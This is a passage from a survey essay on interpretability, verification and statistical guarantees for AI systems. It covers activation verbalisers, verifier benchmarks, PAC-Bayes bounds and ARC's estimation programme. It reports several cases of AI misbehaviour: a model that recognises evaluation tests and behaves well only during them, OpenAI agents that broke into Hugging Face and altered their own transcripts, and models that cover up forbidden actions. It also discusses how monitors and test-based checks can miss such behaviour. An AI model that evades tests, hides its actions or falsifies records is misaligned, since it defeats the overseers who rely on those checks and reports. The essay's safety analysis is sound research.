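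The descriptions also contain many errors. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four verbalisers that Anthropic had released for open models. For each verbaliser, more than 75 per cent of the claims contradicted the text the model had been reading or had no support in it. For example, one text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description included the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell instead. Yet a second model that saw only the descriptions could answer questions about the text's topic, tense or sentiment with 79 to 86 per cent accuracy. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking those themes by other means.

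More training does not seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed roughly flat, and when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three smaller models, it rose as reconstruction improved. The reward helps to explain why. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that says "east or west" is true and rules out half the possibilities, but the average of east and west is zero, so the description does not improve the reconstructor's best single guess, and the verbaliser gets no reward for it. But an invented name is rewarded if it happens to move the reconstruction in the right direction. When Lek and colleagues changed the reward to count information like "east or west", false claims grew more slowly, but the model still made them.

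*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the objection more general, arguing that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. This seems right, and it matters most for claims about the network's reasoning, which nobody can check against the text. A score of 0.7 also leaves 30 per cent of the variance unexplained, and the part that matters for safety could be in that remainder.

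The method also requires a lot of computation. The verbaliser generates about 500 fragments of text for each activation it describes, so the researchers find it impractical to cover a whole conversation longer than about ten thousand fragments.

### Why two leading teams changed course

In his essay, Amodei set the goal of developing something like a very precise MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. The two best-known industrial teams have since moved away from that goal.

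In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety, with measurable tasks to check progress. Nanda gave two reasons. The first was that his team had spent the first half of 2024 improving the scores of sparse autoencoders and learned little about whether they were useful. The second was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that behaved perfectly in tests of misbehaviour because it could tell that they were tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it. This made the tests work again without using any of the field's elaborate reverse-engineering.

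A year later, Anthropic's team also changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text works well enough that Anthropic uses such tools in its monitors, though not as a primary line of defence. Other work is also more urgent. Researchers need to find out why models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may soon miss more, because newer models can solve harder problems without writing down the steps.

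The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how limited the tools still are. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI working out what its agents had done. Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts written by the agents. METR found that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the words "activation" and "interpretability" do not appear in METR's 91-page report.

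These decisions are evidence about what produces useful results within a year or two. They are weaker evidence about whether full understanding is possible, since a team with urgent incidents to investigate would have reason to change its priorities either way.

### The case for full understanding

Nick Cammarata, who studies neurons at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field gave up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the famous examples of superposition were mistakes. Many of them came from an image network whose design faults made its later layers hard to read. With ordinary design improvements and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

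Language models also seem better understood than they used to be. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 per cent of the neurons it examined. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and each direction is called a pole. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, now suggest that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata thinks most poles that appear to mix several jobs developed from a single idea. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself".

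Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on where one sets the thresholds. Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide support for it in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They found that single neurons can steer a model about as well as trained tools, though they usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, which a test of the model's answers could easily miss.

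If these results hold up, they remove one reason for thinking that networks are unreadable in principle, but a guarantee would need much more. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, so the 2 to 4 per cent of poles left unexplained would number between 65,000 and 130,000. Knowing what each part does also does not explain how millions of them work together. The labels come from texts on which researchers saw the neurons respond. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that the field originally hoped to anticipate problems that nobody had yet seen, and labels based on familiar text may not hold for those problems.

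The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights without a human-readable explanation. This would be an alternative to both the pragmatic approach and full understanding.

### Safety by trial and error

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* argues that developers can make the first human-level AI systems safe without deep understanding. The developer trains a model and audits it with many methods, such as interpretability tools, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring after release. If any of these reveals a warning sign, the developer looks for the likely cause, returns to an earlier stage of training, changes something and tries again.

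The plan rests on two hypotheses. One is that this loop will end after a fairly small number of attempts with a model that sets off no alarms. The other is that such a model is very likely to be well aligned, meaning it has the aims its developers intended. The essay openly gives up on "highly-confident, principled arguments for safety", because a proper theory would probably arrive too late. It argues that half a dozen good checks should be enough, since a misaligned model would have to get past all of them at once.

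Some arithmetic shows what this depends on. Let a be the chance that one attempt at training produces an aligned model, and m the chance that a misaligned model passes every check. Suppose that aligned models always pass and that the attempts are independent. Then the chance that the model which finally passes is misaligned is

(1 − a)m ÷ [(1 − a)m + a].

If m is 5 per cent and a is 50 per cent, the model that passes has about a 5 per cent chance of being misaligned, and the loop takes two attempts on average. If m stays the same but a is only 5 per cent, that chance rises to almost half, and the loop takes about ten attempts. The checks are therefore reassuring only if ordinary training already works fairly well. The essay makes a similar point about prior beliefs, and adds that each round of retraining selects slightly for models that evade the checks.

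Many checks keep m low only if they fail independently. Six independent checks that each miss 40 per cent of misaligned models would together miss 0.4 per cent. But if 5 per cent of misaligned models can recognise every test and behave well during it, no number of behavioural tests will bring m below 5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect scores show that this is a practical concern, and that examining the inside of the network can expose it.

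Evidence from 2026 moderately supports the first hypothesis. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten kinds of failure, including violations of privacy, by searching the literature and retraining models. It found fixes for all ten that improved the relevant benchmarks without making the models less capable, so the loop can often be ended.

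The second hypothesis is more doubtful, because a better score on a check may not mean better behaviour elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues tested older Claude models on fictional ethical dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. In terms of the formula, such a fix raises m but not a. Training the models to advise people on their ethical dilemmas was much less like the test but worked much better, cutting misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Lindsey judged in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

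This does not defeat the proposal, because Kutasov and colleagues used audits that the training had not targeted to discover that the fix was narrow, which is how the bumpers are supposed to work. But developers have to keep some checks out of the loop entirely, and they can tell how far a fix extends only within what those checks cover.

Checks also work only if they are running. OpenAI wrote that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but that system was not running at the time. OpenAI's account supports the essay's view that people can detect dangerous behaviour with known methods, at least in current models.

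It is less clear how long that will last. The essay's claims cover only systems that are not far better than people at reasoning and cannot do much more unwritten reasoning than the models of 2025. Anthropic has since found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

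## What can be proved about a network without explaining it

A developer can prove some things about a network without the explanations of how it works that interpretability researchers are looking for. The weights fix every step of the calculation, so a program can use them to compute limits on the output for a whole range of inputs. Anyone who can run the network on randomly drawn cases can also put a limit on how often it fails, whatever is inside it. Both methods already give guarantees, though usually of fairly narrow properties.

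### Bounds over a range of inputs

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which can be anything from 0 to 1. It has two neurons and adds up their outputs:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Testing can't prove that y never exceeds some limit, because there are infinitely many inputs.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes a range for the result of each step. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does the second neuron's output. Therefore y is at most 3.

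That is a valid proof, but the true maximum is 2. The first neuron outputs 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, while the second outputs 2 only when both inputs are 1. Interval arithmetic ignores that the neurons share their inputs. The error tends to grow with every layer, so for a deep network the final range may be too wide to be useful.

Better methods bound each neuron with a straight line instead of a fixed number, which keeps the connection to the inputs. When a is between −1 and 1, ReLU(a) is at most (a + 1)/2. The second neuron's input is never negative, so its ReLU changes nothing. This gives

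y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₁ + x₂) = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5,

which is at most 2.5.

Splitting the problem into cases removes the rest of the error. If x₁ is at least x₂, then y = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If x₁ is smaller, the first neuron outputs zero and y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2. The best verification programs do this automatically, with a procedure called branch and bound. They calculate a bound, and if it is too loose to prove the property, they pick a neuron whose input could be positive or negative, split the problem in two and try again on each half. They stop when they have proved the property in every branch or found an input that violates it.

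### Why exact checking is hard

Each split doubles the number of cases, so 300 undecided neurons could require 2³⁰⁰ cases. Good bounds settle most cases early, but probably no method can avoid this exponential growth every time. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that exact checking of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so it belongs to a large family of problems for which no known method is always fast.

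We can see why by turning a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, is to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A typical clause is "A or B or not C". If 1 means true and 0 means false, this clause fails only when A and B are 0 and C is 1, so ReLU(C − A − B) is 1 if it fails and 0 if it holds. With one such neuron per clause, the network's first output counts the failed clauses.

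A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which mean nothing in the puzzle. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so a second output that sums it over all the variables is zero only when every variable is 0 or 1. Some input makes both outputs zero if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve every such puzzle fast, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

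The worst case does not always occur in practice. The latest annual contest for verifiers included 100 randomly generated puzzles in this form, with up to 100 variables each. Four of the 13 programs solved them all, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues' *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The main part of the contest had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a range of inputs, and a property to prove or refute within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, came from a team at the University of Illinois. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182, which left 209 problems unsettled. The runner-up settled 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

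The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The largest network in the contest, which classifies photographs, has 138 million weights, and the winner proved all 18 properties set for it, but some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change. Another network has 67 million weights but just two inputs.

Transformers are much harder to verify. The contest's two image-classifying transformers have fewer than 80,000 weights each, and their designers had already simplified them to make verification easier. The task was to prove that the label stays the same if every pixel changes by up to one brightness step out of 255. The winner proved this in 123 of 200 cases. Another program reported proofs in all 200, but its result is doubtful. This set of problems contains few false properties that would expose a faulty verifier, and the same program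 lost points for ten answers elsewhere. The largest language models have more than a million times as many weights as these transformers.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a state-of-the-art example for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network labelled 83.5 per cent of test images correctly. For 66.0 per cent of test images, the label was correct and a verifier could prove that it would not change if every pixel changed by up to two brightness steps. For a network trained to withstand eight steps, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

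Verifiers do best on small networks with few inputs. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks, with 300 neurons each, that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network receives five numbers that describe the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft. When researchers first checked these networks, some proofs took days and others never finished. In 2026 three programs settled all 186 problems in under two minutes each. The properties they checked are also closer to what people mean by safety. For example, the network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

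Verifiers are less trustworthy than the small proof checkers behind seL4, because they are complicated programs with bugs. Eight of the 13 verifiers in the competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or came without a valid counterexample. The organisers hope that verifiers will eventually have to produce proofs that another program can check. Many verifiers also reason about exact numbers, but computers round them, so a network that narrowly satisfies a property in exact arithmetic may violate it when it runs on a real machine.

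### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works for much larger networks because it needs only their outputs. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published its standard form in 2019. The user makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common label. The noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

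Suppose the network gives label A to at least a fraction p_A of noisy copies, and any other label to at most a fraction p_B. Then the smoothed classifier will also return A for every image within a distance

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of the original. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, and the distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in their pixel values.

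The formula comes from the worst case over all networks. Changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The network that would lose label A fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, with A on one side and the rival label beyond it. For that network, moving the image by r lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by r/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by the same amount, and the two become equal when r = R. Any other network keeps label A for at least that distance.

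With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.33 and −2.33, so R is about 1.16. In a photograph made up of 150,528 numbers between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), a distance of 1.16 is enough to change one number from 0 to 1. If the change is spread evenly over all the numbers, each can change by only 0.003, or about three quarters of one brightness step.

The user also has to estimate p_A by sampling. If 300 noisy copies all get the same label, p_A is at least 0.99 with 95 per cent confidence. Doubling the radius with the same noise would require a p_A of about 0.999998, which would take nearly two million copies to establish. Stronger noise also increases the radius but makes images harder to recognise. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, which is slower than the original network and often less accurate.

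### From "no change" to "no harm"

Most of these guarantees are that a network's answer will not change within a small distance of some known input. If the network was wrong about that input, it will stay wrong. The guarantees don't cover inputs unlike any known example, which is where people most need them. Sometimes the answer should also change after a tiny edit, such as adding the word "not" to an instruction, which reverses its meaning.

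One set of contest problems shows how hard it is to apply the idea to language. It uses small networks that detect when someone asks a chatbot a medical question or asks whether it is a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The designers generated many variations of a sentence with the same meaning and drew the smallest box containing all their lists. The verifiers then had to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The winner proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662.

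Even the 418 proofs cover boxes of numbers rather than meanings, so a new way of asking the same question may fall outside the box, and some points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs also leave out the language model that produces the numbers, and that model is far larger than the network they cover.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more general limit, which is that without a mathematical model of the world, one can prove only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. People usually care about the outcome. For example, the harm in deleting a file depends on whether a backup exists, which can't be determined from the network alone. ACAS Xu partly avoids the problem because five numbers describe most of what matters, and experts could specify the right advice. Nobody can so briefly describe the surroundings of an AI agent that reads email and runs programs.

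### Counting failures

Testing doesn't require a formal definition of harm, because a person can judge each result. After n random cases without a failure, a tester can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, whatever the network's size or design.

To certify a failure rate below one in a million, the tester needs three million cases without a failure. A single failure raises the total to about 4.7 million. If the cases are AI agent tasks that each cost a dollar to run and check, the test costs at least $3 million, and the developer has to repeat it after every change to the network. A network also has to be much better than the target to be likely to pass. One that fails once in two million cases meets the target but has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through three million without a failure.

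Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely, and conclude that it "probably" fails less than once in a million miles. The evidence for this is rather weak, because a car that averages one failure per million miles would have a 37 per cent chance of passing the same test. At 95 per cent confidence, the test supports only an upper limit of three failures per million miles. The paper adds that even a correct limit may not last, because other drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them.

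The bound applies only to the mix of cases in the test. Suppose a system fails on every request of one rare kind, which makes up one case in ten million. A test of three million cases has a 74 per cent chance of including none of them. The system then passes, correctly, because its failure rate is far below one in a million. If users later discover this kind of request and it grows to one case in a hundred, the failure rate rises 100,000-fold to 1 per cent, even though the tester made no mistake and nobody changed the system.

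If the cases change after the test, but no kind of case becomes more than k times as common as it was in the test, the failure rate is still below 3k/n. But someone has to know k, and k has no limit for cases that the test could never have produced, which are the cases an attacker will look for. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although people had tested it in detail for months. They also point out that a hidden trigger planted in a network could be "cryptographically hard to detect", so that even a very long search would be unlikely to find it.

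Combining safeguards doesn't avoid the need for this much testing. Two safeguards that each fail once in a thousand cases would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent, but confirming that rate directly would again take three million cases.

### Bounds from short descriptions

A tester has to use cases that the developer kept out of training, because a network may do well on its training examples by memorising them. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds remove this restriction by letting a developer use the same examples for training and for the guarantee. The bounds include a penalty that depends on how much information the trained network contains.

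The simplest version starts by giving every possible network h a share P(h), before anyone looks at the data, so that the shares add up to at most 1. For any one network, the chance that its error rate on m random examples is lower than its true error rate by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²). We choose t separately for each network to make this chance equal to δ·P(h). Added up over all networks, these chances come to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every network satisfies

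true error ≤ training error + √( [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2m ).

This holds for all networks at once, so it holds for whichever one training produces. A convenient choice is a share of about 2^(−B) for a network that takes B bits to write down, which makes ln(1/P(h)) about 0.7B. The penalty then reaches 100 per cent when B is roughly three times the number of examples. A network with billions of weights would therefore get no guarantee from a few hundred thousand examples.

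Researchers can avoid this problem by starting from an existing network and counting only what further training changes. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) did this in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, for AI judges that label another model's answers as safe or unsafe. They froze judges of up to 8 billion weights and trained a tiny adjustment. The most extreme version gives each of a judge's 32 layers one new number, rounded to two bits, plus a 16-bit scale that all the layers share, for a total of 80 bits. With the 300,000 examples of one benchmark, the simple formula gives a penalty of about one percentage point. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, produced adjustments of at least 800,000 bits, for which the penalty is about 96 points.

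Lamb and colleagues used a tighter formula to certify, with 95 per cent confidence, that five judges would err on at most 16.9 to 22.6 per cent of such cases, depending on the judge. LoRA yielded no useful guarantee, even though judges trained with it had error rates 2 to 7 percentage points lower in tests.

The mathematical bound is nearly tight here, but the judges are still far from reliable. A judge with an average error rate of one in five could also miss every answer of some rare and dangerous kind. The theorem assumes that the examples were not used to build the original judge, which is hard to confirm for a benchmark that has been public since 2023. The guarantee no longer holds if anyone changes the supervised model or its instructions, or if its users start making different requests.

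Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended the method to training by reward. They trained an adjustment of ordinary size to a model with 4 billion weights, then trained a tiny adjustment to imitate the adjusted model. The bound still holds because it depends on the final network, not on how they trained it. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 per cent of the measured accuracy, and 9 to 51 per cent above the original model's.

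Guarantees for whole language models are much looser. The first useful ones, in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), applied to models so heavily compressed that they wrote ungrammatical text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues found a way to count each fragment of text as an example instead of each document, giving them 1.2 trillion examples. They proved that the 70-billion-weight version of LLaMA2, with its weights rounded to two bits, picks the wrong next fragment at most 58.3 per cent of the time. The limit for the 7-billion-weight version was 47.5 per cent. Random guessing would be wrong 99.99 per cent of the time.

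The larger model has the weaker guarantee because it takes more bits to describe. By the simple formula, the penalty makes up about 20 of its 58 points, compared with about 6 of the smaller model's 47. The result covers only contexts that appear in the data, with the next fragment drawn afresh. It also applies to the rounded model and may not hold for the original, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out.

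### Random labels and the older theory

Until about ten years ago, the standard theory explained a model's success on new data mainly by the model's limited flexibility. One measure of flexibility, Rademacher complexity, is how well the best network of a given design can match training labels assigned by coin toss. If even that network gets little more than half of them right, a high score on the real labels is unlikely to be luck, and one can prove that the score on new data will be similar.

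In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and trained standard networks on them. The networks learned every label but did no better than chance on new images. Networks of the same design trained on the true labels got most new images right. Bounds on the error on new images that are based on the flexibility of the design have to be the same in both cases, so they could not guarantee better than chance in either. Such bounds often give nothing useful for today's language models either, according to *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025).

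Description length does distinguish the two cases. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, so a network that reproduces them all almost certainly takes at least about that many bits to describe. The penalty in the simple formula is then about 107 per cent, so the formula rightly gives no guarantee. A network that has learned real regularities can have a much shorter description. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used a PAC-Bayes bound to get one of the first useful guarantees for a modern network, a small one that reads handwritten digits.

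This still leaves unexplained why training finds networks with short descriptions when others would fit the data equally well. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the reason for language models. When developers divide a growing computing budget efficiently between model size and data, they use about 20 fragments of text per weight at every scale. With that ratio fixed, the bound gets tighter as models grow, because their loss varies less from one fragment to the next and rounding their weights does less damage.

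In a typical case, the bound allows the loss on new text to exceed the training loss by 1.8 nats (a nat is a unit of information). The training loss is about 2 nats, and guessing would give 11. The real gap is extremely small, so the bound is valid but very loose. The researchers tested their account on models called Pythia, but had to leave out the largest because rounding degraded it too much. They also could not explain why the training loss falls so regularly as models grow.

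### A possible science of learning

Some theorists now think a full explanation is within reach. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory of training, which they call "learning mechanics", is taking shape and will resemble a branch of physics. Their evidence includes simplified networks with exact solutions, how networks behave as their width goes to infinity, and simple laws for how the loss falls with scale. They also point to rules for transferring training settings from small models to large ones, and to regularities across quite different network designs.

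A very small example gives an idea of the exact solutions. A "network" multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and has to learn to multiply by λ. The loss is ½(λ − ab)². If the two weights start out equal and very small, and training takes tiny steps, the product s = ab follows

ds/dt = 2s(λ − s).

This equation describes an S-shaped curve. For a long time s barely changes, and then it rises quickly to λ. The delay is roughly proportional to 1/λ, so larger networks of this kind learn the strongest patterns in the data first, with a plateau before each one. Researchers often see similar plateaus and sudden improvements in real networks.

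Simon and colleagues write that the main obstacle is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*", because researchers can record every weight and every step of training. They still can't use that access to predict what a network will do, partly because learning is complex. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that theory still plays little part in everyday practice, and that no one has yet found a simple description of the data networks learn from.

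Even if the programme succeeds, it may not produce strong guarantees, because it aims to predict averages and other broad statistics accurately rather than to prove limits on the worst case. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas because no single molecule matters much, but one unusual action by a powerful AI system could matter more than the average of a million ordinary ones.

The theory would help most if it could predict how a network behaves on unfamiliar kinds of input. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a rigorous theory of generalisation might let people extrapolate from tests in a limited setting to a wider one, which would make distribution shift less of a problem for every statistical guarantee. Nobody has such a theory yet. Scaling laws, the field's best-known success at prediction, mostly forecast how larger models will do on text similar to their training data.

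## Turning explanations of a network into guarantees

A verifier that uses no information about how a network works may have to split the problem into an enormous number of cases. Some researchers hope to do better by first finding out how a particular network works and then using that understanding to build a proof.

### How understanding shortens a proof

To prove that a program always returns the larger of two ten-digit numbers, someone who can only run it has to try nearly 10²⁰ pairs. If they can read the code and see that it subtracts one number from the other and checks the sign, the proof takes a few lines.

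Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this with neural networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers, each starting from different random weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one layer and about 8,300 weights, and on average they were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs.

The researchers then worked out how the networks do it. A network takes a weighted average of its inputs, giving each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it. If the two largest inputs are 60 and 59, then 60 gets about three quarters of the weight, and if the gap is wider it gets nearly all of it. The network then outputs whichever number dominates the average.

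There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the team could try them all and see how much of the true accuracy a shorter proof recovered. Their first short cut uses the averaging. If a network is right on certain simple inputs, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more mixed inputs that combine them. Further short cuts treat all the much smaller numbers alike, or replace parts of the network with simpler approximations. The team tried 102 strategies in all, including these:

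| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat much smaller numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder handling of shared inputs | 2 million | 34.9% |
| One of the crudest approximations | 2 million | 0.0003% |

Understanding the averaging step reduced the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million, while weakening the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next reduction was only sixteenfold and weakened the guarantee by another 25 points.

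The fall from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent has the same cause as the loose bound that interval arithmetic gave for the two-neuron network. Two parts of the calculation depend on the same input, and bounding them separately allows that input to have a different value in each. Gross and colleagues recovered much of the loss by moving everything that depends only on the shared input into one part before bounding the two.

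Researchers can also use proofs of this kind to grade explanations. When Gross and colleagues compared proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually better for networks that fitted the simple account more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to score any explanation of a network's mechanism for accuracy and simplicity, but nobody seems to have extended it to a large language model.

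### Why the errors pile up

The main obstacle is noise. The weights in the average come from multiplying several matrices (tables of numbers). In each matrix, one simple pattern accounts for most of the effect, and the rest is small and has no obvious structure. When the team replaced every matrix with its main pattern, they had to allow for the leftover parts combining in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

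If 10,000 errors are each +1 or −1 with random signs, their sum is typically about 100 in size, but the worst case is 10,000. If every layer of a network adds up errors like this, the worst case could be 100 times the typical case after one layer and a million times after three.

To rule out the worst case, a prover has to explain why the errors don't compound. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation that a person could understand. If so, people won't be able to write such proofs for deep networks even when they understand the main algorithm perfectly. The researchers suggest arguing about typical cases instead of worst cases.

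### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded that project, had already proposed such arguments in 2022. The proposal started from the presumption of independence, which means treating two things as unrelated until someone finds a reason they are related, and then correcting the estimate.

Number theorists often reason this way. Near one billion, about one number in 21 is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime for about one n in 430. But if n is a large prime, it is odd, so n + 2 is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime. Correcting for this, and for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on, gives about one in 325, which agrees well with actual counts. This is not a proof, and another overlooked connection could still change the answer.

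The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) uses a similar example to explain how such an estimate differs from sampling. The problem is to find what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number and −1 if it has an odd number, so that λ(12) = −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. We want the average

S = (λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(2³⁰)) / 2³⁰.

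Suppose we check 10,000 numbers at random and find 5,050 with an even count and 4,950 with an odd count, so the values of λ add up to 100. Someone who relies on sampling divides by 10,000 and estimates S as 0.01. ARC instead presumes that λ is +1 half the time and that its values are unrelated. We then learn nothing about the other numbers from the ones we checked, so we divide the same 100 by 2³⁰ and get about 0.0000001.

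If the values behave like coin tosses, the size of S is typically about 1/√(2³⁰), or 0.00003. The second estimate is then off by roughly that much. Sampling 10,000 numbers typically gives an error of 0.01, which is more than 300 times as large.

ARC noted in its June 2026 overview that the independence assumption was unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The part that matters here does follow, because the hypothesis implies that the sum stays roughly as small as a sum of coin tosses would. But the estimate's accuracy doesn't depend on whether anyone has a proof.

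The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate like this mechanistic. Such an estimate can't rely on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, either in the whole network or in any part of it. This can be a serious handicap. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) considers a network that outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs someone tries, after a rough argument had suggested an average of 0. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator has to use 1 for those hundred inputs and presume 0 for the rest, unless someone can explain why the network outputs 1.

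ARC accepts the handicap because an AI system can behave well when tested and differently later. Sampling can give a wrong estimate for such a system, however many tests the system passes. A mechanistic estimator counts passing tests as evidence only if something in the system's weights explains why it would behave the same way elsewhere.

### Two principles

The method is useful only if the missing explanations exist. ARC believes they do. Its no-coincidence principle is that if something happens despite being extremely unlikely by a reasonable first estimate, there is a structural reason for it. For example, suppose a long circuit of random reversible gates on five bits returns every input unchanged. The circuit could have rearranged the 32 possible inputs in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways, so ARC would look for a pattern in the gates rather than attribute the result to chance.

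The matching sampling principle is ARC's more precise version for networks. Suppose we have enough computing time to run a network N times. If V is the variance of its output, the average of N random runs has an expected squared error of V/N. The principle says that for every network design there is a mechanistic estimator, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation, such that in about the same computing time

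average squared error ≤ V/N.

The explanation may be as long as the list of weights, up to a constant factor. Unlike most interpretability research, including work on features and circuits, this approach doesn't require a person to understand the explanation. Only the estimator has to be able to use it.

An early version of the principle had a loophole that let the explanation contain the answer. In the current version, the estimator has to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, too many for the explanation to list the answers. The principle still isn't a formal conjecture, because ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic".

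An estimator that only matched sampling would not improve safety, but the Alignment Research Center expects one that can match sampling on every network to do far better on networks with a lot of structure. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold together, each with a chance of one in a million. If an analysis of the weights shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three chances separately takes about three million samples, while estimating the combined chance directly would take about 10¹⁸. Developers who combine several safeguards similarly have to assume that the safeguards fail independently, and an explanation of the network could give them a reason to believe it.

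### Averages without running the network

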